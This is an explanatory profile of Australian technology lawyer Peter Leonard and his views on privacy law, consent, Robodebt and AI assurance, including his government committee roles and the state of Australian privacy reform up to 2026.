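# Peter Leonard on AI law and Australia's approach to AI guardrails

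## Who is Peter Leonard, and what part has he played in Australian AI policy?

Peter Leonard is an Australian technology lawyer and consultant in Sydney who writes about privacy, automated decisions and AI governance. He helped found the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, left its partnership in 2017, and has since run a consultancy, Data Synergies, and taught part-time at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Governments have appointed him to several committees that advise ministers, commissioners and agencies on data and AI but cannot make law or approve systems. His influence on policy has come through that advice and his writing, while much of his paid work is for the businesses that any new rules would bind.

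### Career

Leonard came to AI from telecommunications law. According to his LexisNexis author profile, *Peter Leonard*, he was closely involved in the frameworks that let rival networks connect and customers move between them, and he wrote codes of practice for radiocommunications and media. In 2012 the industry body Communications Alliance named him Australia's Communications Ambassador. He was the only lawyer to have received the award when LexisNexis wrote the profile. Australian telecommunications regulation relies heavily on codes that industry drafts and a regulator registers, so he had spent years on the mechanics of compliance before he turned to AI.

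Leonard led the technology and data practice at Gilbert + Tobin while the firm grew from four partners to more than eighty, according to UNSW. After retiring as a partner, he stayed on as a consultant. Data Synergies advises organisations on the problems that come with advanced data analytics, AI and automated decision-making (using software to make a decision about a person, or to produce output that an official or employee relies on). It also advises on what he calls multiparty data ecosystems, in which several organisations pool or exchange data.

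His current university title is less certain. In May 2024 UNSW described him as a part-time Professor of Practice in its Business School, working in both the school of management and governance and the school of information systems. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists an adjunct professorship in the law faculty's School of Private and Commercial Law from January 2025 in its profile *Peter Leonard*, but no UNSW source confirms this. The Office of the National Data Commissioner still gave the Business School title in May 2026, in *The National Data Advisory Council*, though its note on him is out of date in other respects. There is better evidence for the Business School post, but he may well hold both.

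### Government committees

His most direct role in AI policy was in New South Wales (NSW). iTnews, in *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*, listed him as one of the eleven original members of the state's AI advisory committee, chaired by chief data scientist Ian Oppermann. It also listed Edward Santow as human rights commissioner, a post he left in mid-2021, so the committee dates from that year or shortly before. The committee is now called the AI Review Committee, and it reviews the riskier AI systems that state agencies propose.

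Leonard no longer seems to be a member of the committee. In September 2025 the NSW Government appointed Santow as its first independent chair and added seven new members, bringing the total to sixteen, according to InnovationAus in *NSW government sets up centralised AI office*. A year later, Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* listed only twelve people, and Leonard was not among them. It is unclear whether he left in the reshuffle or in the months after it. Several biographies, including The Org's, still list him as a member. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) has also announced a separate, federal AI Review Committee.

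He also sat on the state's Information and Privacy Advisory Committee, which advises the two commissioners for privacy and for public access to government information. The government announced the committee's membership in December 2020 (GovTech Review, *NSW Govt forms Information and Privacy Committee*, 2020), and by May 2024 Leonard was one of two members from business. The Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Annual Report 2023/24* recorded four meetings that year, with topics including automated decisions and AI in government. The committee then stalled, with positions vacant by the end of June 2024 and ministers still considering applications a year later, according to the commission's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). Members serve terms of at most three years unless ministers reappoint them, and there is no sign that Leonard returned, so he has probably left this committee too.

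Leonard's one clearly current government role is at the federal level, on the National Data Advisory Council. He joined in March 2024, and the Office of the National Data Commissioner still listed him in May 2026. The council advises the commissioner on how federal agencies share data, including the ethics of sharing and the balance with privacy. The council, and so his seat, depends on the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, which lapses on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament extends it. The government asked the economist Stephen King whether Parliament should. According to the Department of Finance's summary, King (2026), in *Statutory Review of Data Availability and Transparency Act Final Report*, concluded that the Act has not been effective, needs significant amendment, and should be left to lapse if it is not amended. The government had not yet responded when the department wrote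 its summary.

A second federal appointment may have expired. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Consumer Data Right—Data Standards Advisory Committee) Appointment 2025* (2025) made Leonard privacy representative on the Data Standards Advisory Committee for one year from 1 August 2025, and it is unclear whether he received a further term. The committee advises on technical standards for the Consumer Data Right, a scheme that lets people direct a company such as their bank to pass their data to another firm.

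The Australian Cyber Conference's 2024 speaker profile, *Peter Leonard*, lists him as a member of the expert group on AI, data and privacy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that publishes widely used principles on AI. The website The Org lists the same role as current. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so the OECD's own membership list would be better evidence.

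In June 2019, Leonard chaired the Law Society of NSW's privacy and data law committee, a committee on AI at the Australian Computer Society, and the data workstream of an industry alliance for internet-connected devices, according to the Law Society's *About our presenter* (2019). By May 2024, UNSW described him as the immediate past chair of all three.

The same few people appear repeatedly in these appointments. Oppermann, who chaired the first NSW committee, signed Leonard's 2025 appointment as chair of the federal data standards body. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses sat with Leonard on that body, and the James Martin Institute lists both of them, along with Oppermann and Santow, for a project on AI for the public good. Australia's circle of AI policy advisers is small, so agreement among several of its committees may be less independent than the number of committees suggests.

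### The position he writes from

Leonard's clients include analytics companies, businesses building AI products, large corporations and government agencies. The Law Society of NSW (2020) listed among his services help in "dealings with government, policy makers, and regulators" in Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asia. He also chairs the company Dynamic Crowd Measurement and is a director of Iridium Satellite Australia, Bodd and Elker.

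His industry roles bear more directly on privacy. The Association for Data-driven Marketing and Advertising (ADMA), whose members have a stake in what the law lets them do with customer data, names him as chair of its Regulatory and Advocacy Working Group in its profile *Peter Leonard*. He also chairs a privacy compliance committee for the Australian Data and Insights Association. So for at least part of his year as privacy representative on the data standards committee, he was also leading the marketing industry's advocacy group. This could suggest that both sides trust his expertise, or that privacy lacked a representative of its own. The public record does not show what he argued for in either role.

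These ties do not settle whether his arguments are right, and they do not all favour the same position. He is best known for arguing that privacy law relies too much on people's consent. Marketers might welcome that argument, since asking for consent costs them money and loses them customers. But he would replace that reliance with duties on the organisation itself, which would fall on firms like his clients. His affiliations matter more for questions of degree, such as how heavy a duty should be, who checks that a firm has met it, and what happens when the firm has not. On those questions, a consultant who is paid to build compliance frameworks stands to gain from rules that call for them, but he has also seen organisations try to follow them. The UNSW Allens Hub, in *Professor Peter Leonard*, says that his research and consulting share a single focus on "fair and responsible practices and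 processes" in data analytics and AI.

Membership of the NSW privacy committee paid only A$2,000 a year under rates set in 2022, according to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Information and Privacy Advisory Committee Membership and Charter* (2023).

### Telling his views from those of his committees

Peter Leonard has many affiliations, so his name is linked to many documents, but only some of them record what he thinks. His signed papers are the best evidence, because he chooses the claims and sets out the reasoning. Interviews are the next best, since the opinions are his but a journalist selects and shortens them. The UNSW BusinessThink author page *Peter Leonard* includes both kinds. He and his UNSW colleague Kayleen Manwaring wrote the article there on the Internet of Things, while the piece on the law behind COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app, reports his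 comments. His talks show which subjects interest him, but without a transcript it is hard to tell what he concluded. The IAPP, the international association for privacy professionals, lists his sessions in its profile *Peter Leonard*, including a 2024 conference talk titled "Fair and Reasonable Consumer Profiling: Is It Even Possible, and If So, How?"

What Leonard publishes under his own name represents his own views, but submissions and minutes need more careful reading. He has often appeared before parliamentary committees for the Law Council of Australia, the national body of the legal profession, a role in which a lawyer presents the council's position. The frameworks on AI governance and data sharing that he helped the Australian Computer Society develop are also joint work. At the National Data Advisory Council's meeting of November 2024, eight months after he joined, members discussed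 AI and stressed the need for "sector-specific regulations and clearer frameworks". That may be his view, but the published summary does not attribute the remark to anyone, and he was one of many members. The NSW privacy committee's charter formally distinguishes between personal and representative comment, with a request that members limit the public comments they make as its representatives.

### The law that applies to AI in Australia

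Australia has no general AI statute like the one the European Union passed in 2024. The federal government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, but Parliament has not enacted them. AI instead falls under laws that mostly predate it and apply to conduct regardless of the tool used.

If a national retailer buys software to rank job applicants, privacy law governs the personal details it feeds into the software. If the software marks down women or people with disabilities, discrimination law applies, under separate federal statutes on race, sex, disability and age and overlapping state laws. If the vendor exaggerated what the software could do, the retailer may have a claim for misleading conduct under the Australian Consumer Law. The retailer's directors owe the company a duty of care and diligence under the Corporations Act, and could breach it by approving the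 system without examining its risks. If a government department uses similar software to decide who gets a licence, administrative law requires the decision to have a basis in legislation and the process to be fair, and a court can set the decision aside.

No single regulator oversees all of this, and the division between federal and state governments complicates oversight further. The federal Privacy Act 1988 does not generally bind state agencies. NSW agencies must instead comply with the state's Privacy and Personal Information Protection Act 1998 and a separate statute for health records, while Western Australia passed an equivalent privacy law only in 2024. The systems Leonard advised on through his two NSW committees were therefore mostly outside the federal Act, the main focus of his writing on privacy. InnovationAus reported in 2025 that the NSW public sector had almost 200 automated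 decision-making systems, and that agencies had built and deployed most of them without a specific regulatory framework.

The Privacy Act covers federal agencies and many private organisations. It has long exempted most businesses with a yearly turnover of A$3 million or less, but it covers health providers and firms that trade in personal information whatever their size. Registered political parties are also exempt, as are employers for many uses of their staff records. "Personal information" means information or an opinion, true or not, about someone whose identity is known or can reasonably be worked out. The Act can therefore cover an AI system's wrong guess about a named customer.

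The thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) cover each stage of handling personal information. An organisation must have a clear privacy policy, may collect only what it reasonably needs for its functions, and must tell people what it is collecting and why. It may use or disclose the information for that purpose. Any other purpose requires consent or an exception, such as when the new use is related to the original one and the person would reasonably expect it. Other principles cover direct marketing, overseas transfers, accuracy and security, and give people a right to see and correct the information an organisation holds about them. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator, investigates complaints and can take serious cases to court.

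These rules require consent less often than many people suppose. An organisation can collect ordinary personal information without it, but the Act generally requires consent for sensitive information, such as details of health, race or political opinion. Consent also matters when an organisation wants to use old data for a new purpose. AI developers often want to do this, because the records that would train or feed a system usually come from people who provided them for some other reason.

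## Why does he think consent cannot protect privacy, and what would he put in its place?

Leonard thinks most people agree to whatever a company puts in front of them, so a law that makes companies ask more often will do little to protect them. He would reserve consent for unusual or risky uses of data, and make organisations responsible for finding and reducing the harm they might cause. He argued this in mid-2020 in two papers that the OAIC commissioned and in an article for his former firm, Gilbert + Tobin. He notes in both papers that the views are his, not the regulator's.

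### A privacy law with no definition of privacy

The Privacy Act is about 330 pages long but does not define privacy. Under section 13, an organisation interferes with a person's privacy when it breaches an APP or a registered code. Leonard (2020), in *Privacy Harms*, calls this a "fundamental structural flaw", because an organisation can learn from the Act which procedures to follow but not how to judge whether it is hurting anyone. Harm matters legally only in the part of the Act on data breaches, which requires an organisation to notify people when a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. Parliament added a list of objects in 2012, including "responsible and transparent" handling of data. But judges use such lists mainly to choose between possible readings of a provision, and Leonard thinks the APPs can seldom be read in more than one way.

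Under the Act, a company that follows every principle has therefore respected privacy, regardless of what has happened to its customers. The company also has some control over what the principles require, because it writes the notice describing what it will do with the data.

### What "I agree" is worth

Leonard (2020) writes in *Notice, Consent and Accountability* that hardly anyone reads privacy policies, including him. Someone who taps "I agree" on a phone usually accepts terms of service, a privacy policy and a collection notice at once, and the one unusual use of data that might have worried them is buried among the routine ones. Better drafting can only partly fix this, because a short notice leaves out the consequences of giving up the data and a full one is too complex for most people to follow.

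Many people also have no realistic way to refuse. Leonard quotes the scholar Daniel Susser's example of grandparents who accept a social network's terms because they would otherwise miss pictures of their grandchildren. He thinks people feel the same pressure with search engines and job-listing sites.

Leonard argues that people who keep clicking to consent may not understand the harm that unexpected uses of their data could do, and he points out that trust in online businesses has fallen even as the clicking has continued. This is his answer to the objection that these people care little about privacy and that a regulator should not force protection on them. He concedes that there is no convincing evidence either way on whether better notices would help, and that "we simply don't know". His case against relying on consent therefore rests on how people behave now, and a well-designed notice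 that changed their behaviour would weaken it.

He is more confident that requiring consent in more situations would backfire, because companies that expect nearly everyone to say yes have a reason to ask for as much as they can. Others argue that having to ask openly would embarrass companies into dropping their most intrusive practices. Leonard accepts that it would stop some of them, but doubts that it would reduce requests to a manageable number. He also expects the largest platforms to gain, since people who feel dependent on a service will agree to terms they would refuse from a small competitor. He offers no figures for either prediction.

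He would still keep notices. He suggests that a privacy policy is useful even if no customer opens it, though he warns that some privacy professionals may regard this as "heresy". Regulators and advocacy groups can read the policy and hold the company to its promises, and writing it may prompt the company to reconsider. The notice people see when they hand over data should be much shorter and draw attention to whatever they would not expect.

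He would also change how the law decides which data needs the most care. Health information gets extra protection because its misuse can be so damaging, but patients broadly understand that their test results will go to a laboratory or a specialist. The law does not class their shopping and search history as sensitive, yet it may pass through advertising companies they have never heard of. Leonard thinks sharing the shopping and search history can deserve the more prominent warning.

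### Treating people differently without knowing who they are

Consent helps least when a company does not need to know who someone is. Leonard describes companies combining de-identified data with online audience segments to set individual offers and prices. Suppose a car insurer trains a model on de-identified shopping and claims records, and the model finds that people with older phones in certain suburbs rarely compare prices. A woman from one of those suburbs asks for a quote online. The insurer does not know her name, but her phone, location and advertising segment fit the pattern, so it quotes her $1,300. Another visitor with the same car and the same answers is quoted $1,000.

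On Leonard's reading, the Act does not cover that price, because the insurer used nothing that identified her. The Act would have applied if the insurer had looked up her records by name. Consent could not have protected her either. She might have agreed to a supermarket's loyalty scheme without imagining that a copy of her purchase records, without identifying details, would help an insurer price its policies. And if she had refused, the insurer could have learned the same pattern from other shoppers' purchases.

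Leonard calls outcomes like this "algorithmic effects". He avoids the word "profiling" because lawyers associate it with a narrow provision of European law. Some algorithmic effects are harmless or welcome, such as a relevant discount, and he does not want to ban them all. He objects that the Act does not cover them, however much harm they do.

### Why he would not copy the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the usual model for privacy reform, but Leonard disagrees with the many people who call it the gold standard. He regards it as a 20th-century statute that relies on informing individuals and leaving them to choose. He does welcome some of its additions, especially the "legitimate interests" ground, which lets an organisation use data without consent if it has a genuine need and the person's interests do not outweigh that need. This spares people from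 reading about uses they already expect.

He also doubts it would work the same way in Australia. European courts read the GDPR in light of a fundamental right to data protection, which prevails over every permitted ground for using data, including consent. Australia has no such right in its constitution and no federal human rights statute, so an Australian judge applying the same words would have less reason to put the individual first.

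In the Gilbert + Tobin article, Leonard says that the GDPR already broadly requires what he wants, which is for any use of data to be necessary and proportionate to a reasonable goal, and that European business "has not ground to a halt". So he isn't criticising the GDPR for being too strict, and his criticism is less sweeping than it first sounds. His point about Australian courts is stronger, because it means Parliament would have to write the protection into the Privacy Act itself.

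### A duty to look for harm

The provision he drafted to do this would sit alongside the APPs. It would let an organisation collect, use or disclose personal information only if it collects the information fairly and lawfully, and only if three further conditions hold:

- The person will not suffer significant harm as a known or reasonably likely result, including harm done by another organisation that received the data.
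- The organisation does not intrude unreasonably on the person's affairs.
- A reasonable person would consider the use appropriate.

The organisation would have to weigh eleven factors in applying these conditions, including whether the person is likely to understand the effect, whether the use benefits them or society, and what safeguards are in place. Consent is one of the eleven, so ticking a box could count in the organisation's favour but could not be enough on its own.

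The draft also covers using algorithms to differentiate between individuals with methods derived from analysing personal information, so it could apply to the insurance quote. Insurers routinely charge riskier customers more, and a higher premium can cause serious financial harm. Read literally, the condition about significant harm might prohibit ordinary risk-based pricing. If the eleven factors can justify the harm, a regulator or court has to decide how much benefit to other customers is enough. Leonard does not specify in the draft which reading is right. Charging more because someone is unlikely to shop around would be harder to defend either way.

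He wanted two further duties to support this provision. An organisation would have to run a comprehensive privacy programme, a continuing process for finding and reducing risks to the people whose data it holds. It would also have to meet a legal standard of care, and the quality of its programme would be a key factor in deciding whether it met that standard. A small business with little data could run a simpler programme than a bank.

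He took this model largely from a draft American privacy law by the chipmaker Intel. Under Intel's draft, a company would review its programme at least once a year and check whether the data it used to train an algorithm was relevant and accurate, and how far a person should oversee the results. It would break the law if it showed "reckless disregard" for the risk to an individual. Leonard says a legislature could choose a stricter standard, such as ordinary negligence, but he does not choose one himself. An insurer that carelessly failed to check its pricing model might escape liability under a recklessness test, but probably would not under a negligence test.

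Organisations would also need to know which harms to look for. Leonard calls the search for a crisp definition of privacy a "chimera" and recommends that the Act instead include a non-exhaustive list of privacy harms. He reproduces two American lists as models, one of them Intel's. They cover financial loss, physical and psychological harm, damage to reputation, price discrimination, and unfavourable decisions about jobs, credit, insurance or housing. He leaves out a separate category for harm to society, such as a general loss of trust, because he thinks companies would struggle to measure it. His draft provision includes such harm only as a factor to weigh.

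Leonard wants the OAIC to have the powers and resources to enforce these duties. If it does, he would not let individuals sue over a breach, so someone harmed by a careless company would have to rely on the OAIC to act. He also says that anyone designing such a duty must ask whether compliance systems reduce breaches in practice. He cites research on this but does not report what it found. A privacy programme can look thorough and change little, which is the same complaint he makes about consent.

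### Where he disagreed with the OAIC

The OAIC wanted the law to require privacy impact assessments for high-risk uses of data. These are structured reviews of how a project affects privacy and how to reduce the risks. Leonard recommended that the Act recognise them but not make them compulsory.

He objects that a law requiring assessments is hard to write. It must define how risky a project has to be before the duty applies, and how much remaining risk is too much for the project to go ahead. It must also connect the assessment to what the organisation does every day afterwards. He thinks the cut-offs would be somewhat arbitrary, and that some companies would find ways to stay below them. He says many existing assessments just run through the APPs to work out what a notice should contain. Unlike a single assessment, which could soon be out of date, a continuing programme could respond as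 a project changed.

This is a reasonable criticism of assessments that stand alone, but companies would also argue over the thresholds in his own proposal, "significant harm" and "reasonably likely". A compulsory assessment also produces a document that the regulator can demand before anything goes wrong. Since July 2018, a binding code has required federal agencies to carry out an assessment for projects with a high privacy risk, and Leonard's recommendation would not extend that duty to business.

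Leonard was less consistent on whether privacy assessments should be compulsory than the formal recommendation implies. In the Gilbert + Tobin article, from about the same time, he suggested that a modern privacy law might require organisations to assess unfair and unreasonable effects on people, and he described the usual privacy impact assessment as too narrow. He may have meant that only the broader assessment should be compulsory, but he did not reconcile the two positions.

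Leonard described his recommendations as "broadly consistent" with the OAIC's published views. That is fair on the main question of moving responsibility from individuals to organisations. It is less fair on enforcement, because the OAIC had also called for people to have new powers to take legal action over breaches of their privacy.

He also advised Australia to follow good international practice without being a "front-runner", so that its businesses would not face much heavier rules than their foreign competitors. Some parts of his plan fit this advice better than others. He adapted a test that Canada already had, based on what a reasonable person would consider appropriate. But Intel's text was only a proposal, and the Indian privacy bill he cited for a similar programme duty was still before parliament and was withdrawn in 2022. Adopting the whole package in 2020 might have put Australia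 nearer the front than he intended.

### Data that passes between organisations

Much of the data Leonard worries about moves through several organisations, and the one that collected it may lose track of it. He gives the example of a news site that lets an advertising company place tracking code on its pages. The publisher may wrongly assume that someone further along the chain controls what happens to readers' data. Consenting to the publisher's terms does little to protect readers, because they know even less than the publisher about who handles their data.

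He would therefore make the organisation that controls the data monitor how the others use it. The law would also have to specify who carries out each check and whether an organisation is responsible for harm that a partner causes. His draft provision would make an organisation responsible for significant harm that it could reasonably have expected and that is reasonably attributable to its own handling of the data.

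For shared analysis, he recommends replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation) and then adding controls. After assessing the risks, the organisations would restrict the environment in which analysts work, the results that can leave it, who receives those results and what the recipients may do with them. Leonard argues that data handled this way poses less risk than identifiable data used with consent. The limits on results matter most here because, as the insurance example shows, an insurer can treat someone worse even if removing names keeps their records private. Pseudonymisation would therefore not be enough without control over how the insurer uses the model.

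The Australian Computer Society published three papers on data-sharing frameworks between 2017 and 2019. Leonard lists them among his references, but under the society's name alone, so they are not good evidence of which ideas were his.

### What the law has changed since

In 2020 Leonard backed a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, limited to deliberate or reckless conduct that the public interest does not justify. He blamed the proposal's repeated failure on uninterested politicians and a few powerful media companies that called it a threat to journalism. Parliament has since created a similar right through the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, which took effect in June 2025 and exempts journalists. Lane and Jones (2026), in *Round 2! The Australian Government has released the exposure draft*, count it among the few notable changes to Australian privacy law since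 2014. The new right would not help the woman with the insurance quote unless the insurer's conduct amounted to a serious invasion of her privacy.

From 10 December 2026, the 2024 Act also requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information that their software uses to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Leonard says few customers will read these disclosures, but they will give regulators, journalists and advocacy groups a clearer idea of where to look. The duty applies only when the software uses personal information about the individual, so it may not cover decisions about people whom a company has not identified.

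The government's next set of reforms comes closer to his main proposal. On 31 August 2026 it released a draft of the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026, which includes a "fair and reasonable" test for handling data. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), from the Attorney-General's portfolio, describes the test as a way to stop companies collecting more than they need or using data in ways people would never expect. According to A&O Shearman's *New rules of engagement* (2026), the test would be central to a new framework replacing the current principles on collection, use and disclosure. A company could then breach the Act by using data unreasonably, even if its notice was accurate.

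It is hard to say how much of this is due to Leonard. The OAIC had suggested banning unreasonable data practices before he wrote his papers. In its later submission to the government's review of the Act, it proposed a "fair and reasonable" requirement and new accountability duties, and opposed expanding the use of notice and consent (OAIC's *Part 5*). He and the regulator were making much the same argument, and both had a working example in Canada.

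Leonard also warned in 2020 that a fairness test would probably achieve little by itself. He thought experience in Canada and the European Union showed that organisations also need a duty to demonstrate what they are doing to prevent harm. According to Ford, in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, the Bill would require organisations to assess whether their handling of data is fair and reasonable in practice. This partly meets Leonard's position, though a duty to assess does not itself require organisations to run a continuing programme.

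The Bill could also narrow the gap that the insurance example shows. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Privacy Act reforms*, it would widen the definition of personal information from information "about" a person to information that "relates to" them, which would include more online identifiers, location data and inferences about behaviour. If the insurer's guess about an unnamed visitor counted as personal information, the insurer would have to use it fairly. Whether it counted would still depend on whether the visitor was identifiable, whereas Leonard's draft would have directly covered treating the visitor differently.

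The government seems more willing than Leonard to rely on consent in advertising. The Bill would require companies to get consent before sharing data from tracking pixels and cookies (Rijo, 2026, *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels*). Leonard thought advertising networks were obscure enough to justify more prominent warnings, so he might accept a request for consent here. But he predicted that, in general, companies would ask for consent and most people would click yes.

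Submissions on the Bill closed on 18 September 2026. Earlier that month, the government had not yet introduced it to Parliament, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth cautioned that the government might still amend or abandon it.

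## What does he think organisations must do before they rely on AI?

Leonard thinks that before an AI system's output affects anyone, an organisation should find out where the system is unreliable and make sure the people who use it know. He calls this assurance, meaning checks on both the system and the people who rely on it. His main example of what happens without it is Robodebt, a federal scheme that wrongly claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

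### How Robodebt went wrong

From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with income data from the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the department averaged the tax office's figures over a longer period. If the average was higher than the reported income, the recipient had to explain the difference. If they did not, the department raised a debt against them.

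Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only when she has no work, and truthfully reports no income. The scheme divides her annual A$13,000 by 26 and treats her as earning A$500 every fortnight. She therefore seems to have hidden A$6,500 over the 13 fortnights when she had no work, and benefits the department properly paid her look like overpayments. She has to find records of her earnings, possibly from years before, to prove that she reported her income correctly.

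Income averaging gives roughly the right answer for someone with a steady wage. It fails for people with irregular work, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The Royal Commission's expert on averaging explained this in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful, and that officials had warnings from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging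 might be inconsistent with the legislation, and in February 2015 ministers were told in a briefing that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. The scheme ran until November 2019, even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt.

The Robodebt class action settled for about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission later made public thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen, which supported a new allegation that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to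 the death of someone close to them. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should reach claimants between October 2026 and March 2027, while individually assessed claims will take until 2028. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion, including debts the government repaid or cancelled.

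### What Leonard blamed

In June 2021, more than a year before the Royal Commission began, Leonard called Robodebt "clearly illegal" in I by IMD's *How to avoid the ethical pitfalls of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2021). The law required officials to exercise discretion and consider all the relevant facts, and he said they failed to do so when they applied the algorithm to everyone. He thought the problem lay less in the algorithm than in officials who did not learn its limits and relied too heavily on results that were sound in many cases but "quite wrong in others".

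Leonard says that systems often work for people in the middle of the bell curve and fail vulnerable people and minorities. Robodebt's income averaging failed casual workers in this way, and his account explains why the scheme could look sensible to people who saw only typical cases. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University, also blamed human judgement about the machine's limits in the university's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*.

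But his legal explanation is incomplete. Carney, a welfare law scholar, identifies the legal faults as using average income instead of actual income, making recipients disprove the debt, and having no adequate evidence for it. Whether someone earned money in a particular fortnight is a question of fact, so an official who considered every file carefully but had only the average income would still have raised unlawful debts.

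Over-reliance also seems too generous an explanation for Robodebt, given the Royal Commission's evidence. Leonard describes people who trusted a tool because they did not understand it, but some of those responsible for Robodebt had legal advice describing its central flaw. Better training on the algorithm would have done little about a Cabinet proposal that did not mention the flaw. Because the case was settled, no trial has decided what individual officials knew.

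### Would a human decision have been enough?

Leonard's UNSW colleague Rob Nicholls offers a simpler rule in UNSW BusinessThink's *AI and surveillance drive rising concerns over data privacy*. He says AI, particularly in government, should support decisions and a human should make them. In the same article, Leonard again says the usual fault is over-reliance and cites Robodebt.

Whether Robodebt broke Nicholls's rule depends on which human involvement counts. People designed, approved and defended the scheme, and Leonard treats it as a chain of both humans and machines. Carney stresses that the process for notifying people of overpayments was automated and had no human decision-makers. On Carney's view, the rule would have required a major change, with an official deciding on each debt.

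That official might have changed little. If the casual worker's file contained only her averaged income, and the official's managers treated the average as proof, the official would have approved the same debt. This supports Leonard's point that adding a person does not help unless that person knows when the output is likely to be wrong.

The official also needs the power to reject the tool's result. Wright (2026) reports in *No more Robodebt* that the independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament that an automated tool made the final decision on older Australians' home support for most of a year, and that staff could not override results they believed were wrong. Nicholls's rule would prohibit that arrangement, but Leonard's warning about over-reliance would not cover it, because staff who cannot override a tool are not over-relying on it.

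### What he wants organisations to do

Leonard's wider account of governance deals with some of these gaps. He wants organisations to test people, data and software together, because each part can pass its own check while the combination causes harm. In the Robodebt example, the tax office's annual figure and the division by 26 could both be correct. The error arises only when someone treats the result as the worker's earnings for a particular fortnight, and testing the scheme on people with irregular jobs would have exposed it. He also wants organisations to be able to spot unfair results quickly once a system is running, since automated errors usually affect many people at once.

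Leonard thinks organisations must also make someone responsible for each risk. He says data scientists, technology staff and business executives are often unsure which of them should identify a risk and deal with it. In digital advertising, for instance, marketing executives choose the strategy, a technology team runs the software and a third team handles privacy, and he says they have trouble understanding one another. Some companies have appointed a chief data officer to connect them.

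An owner without authority may achieve little. Leonard recognises this, citing the Royal Commission into banking, which noted that bank staff who assess risk have less power than those who run the profitable parts of the business. He argues that an organisation that regards ethics as a cost will always undervalue this work, and says he could find an example in any sector. This lack of power explains Robodebt better than over-reliance does. The lawyers who questioned averaging were up against a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

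He worries most about small, fast-growing companies, which he calls "the really dangerous ones". Large organisations may "fumble their way" to a reasonable decision, but a start-up may have no checks and can reach many people before anyone notices a problem. He therefore wants assurance tools simple enough for such a company to use before it launches a product, and does not want assurance to be left only to large consultancies. But simple tools can miss problems. For example, a short checklist might cover whether the data is accurate, and the Robodebt data could pass that check.

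Leonard has little patience for statements of principle. He compared the federal government's AI ethics principles to the Ten Commandments, and asked whether people would follow them and what would happen if they did not. He thinks governments should first help organisations learn how to get good results, then use a "big stick" on those that ignore or misuse the tools for doing so. He does not say when the tools would be good enough for penalties to begin, and companies that dislike regulation could use this to ask for more time.

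He points to privacy impact assessments as a model because they turn a vague right into specific risks and recommendations. A year earlier he was less favourable and opposed making them compulsory. The two views are compatible if he was praising what a good assessment can do, but they leave open how to get a careless organisation to carry one out.

### The NSW committee and framework

NSW has tried to build such a process for its own agencies. They use its AI Assessment Framework, introduced in 2022 as the AI Assurance Framework, to assess their own projects. They consider how a proposed system could cause harm, judge it against the state's ethics principles and record how they will reduce the risks. Projects that remain risky go to the AI Review Committee for outside advice. Leonard, then a member of the committee, called the framework an "excellent example" of AI governance and said that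 other Australian governments were adopting it.

He described the committee's work in a 2023 podcast, UNSW Business School's *Privacy and Responsible AI*. Lawyers, ethicists, data scientists and AI experts examine a proposal together. They ask whether the agency has checked the quality of its data, what technical, legal and operational safeguards it has, and whether the results come with warnings that their users will understand. They also ask whether the technology and data are reliable enough to justify the agency's reliance on the system. He thought officials had neglected this question in Robodebt. He said the committee wanted to make the use of AI responsible, not to stop it.

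Leonard said the committee was set up to review "all applications" of AI and automated decisions in the NSW government. In practice it has concentrated on the riskier ones, and it depends on agencies to recognise and report their own risks. An agency that wanted to hide a legal problem, as happened with the Robodebt proposal, could describe its project as routine. The committee only advises, so a minister or department head could disregard it, although written advice would make that harder to excuse later.

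### Why generative AI is harder to govern

The NSW framework was not designed for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. In an article from about the end of 2023, Leonard, in *GenAI before the courts*, gave four reasons why it is harder to govern than software built for one purpose:

- It makes mistakes at unpredictable times and presents them convincingly, so people are likely to rely on it too much.
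- Users may put confidential information into a prompt. In the podcast, he gave the example of hospital staff pasting patient notes into ChatGPT to draft a discharge summary.
- Anyone can use it for almost anything, often without their employer having evaluated the tool or the task.
- Public tools carry different risks from systems that an organisation controls and has tested on its own data, so one set of rules may not suit both.

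He expected the confidentiality risk to fall as organisations installed their own systems and people learned to use privacy settings. The third problem may be the hardest to fit with his account of governance, which assumes that an organisation knows it is adopting a system. An employee who opens a chatbot in a browser has skipped the assessment, perhaps without anyone else knowing.

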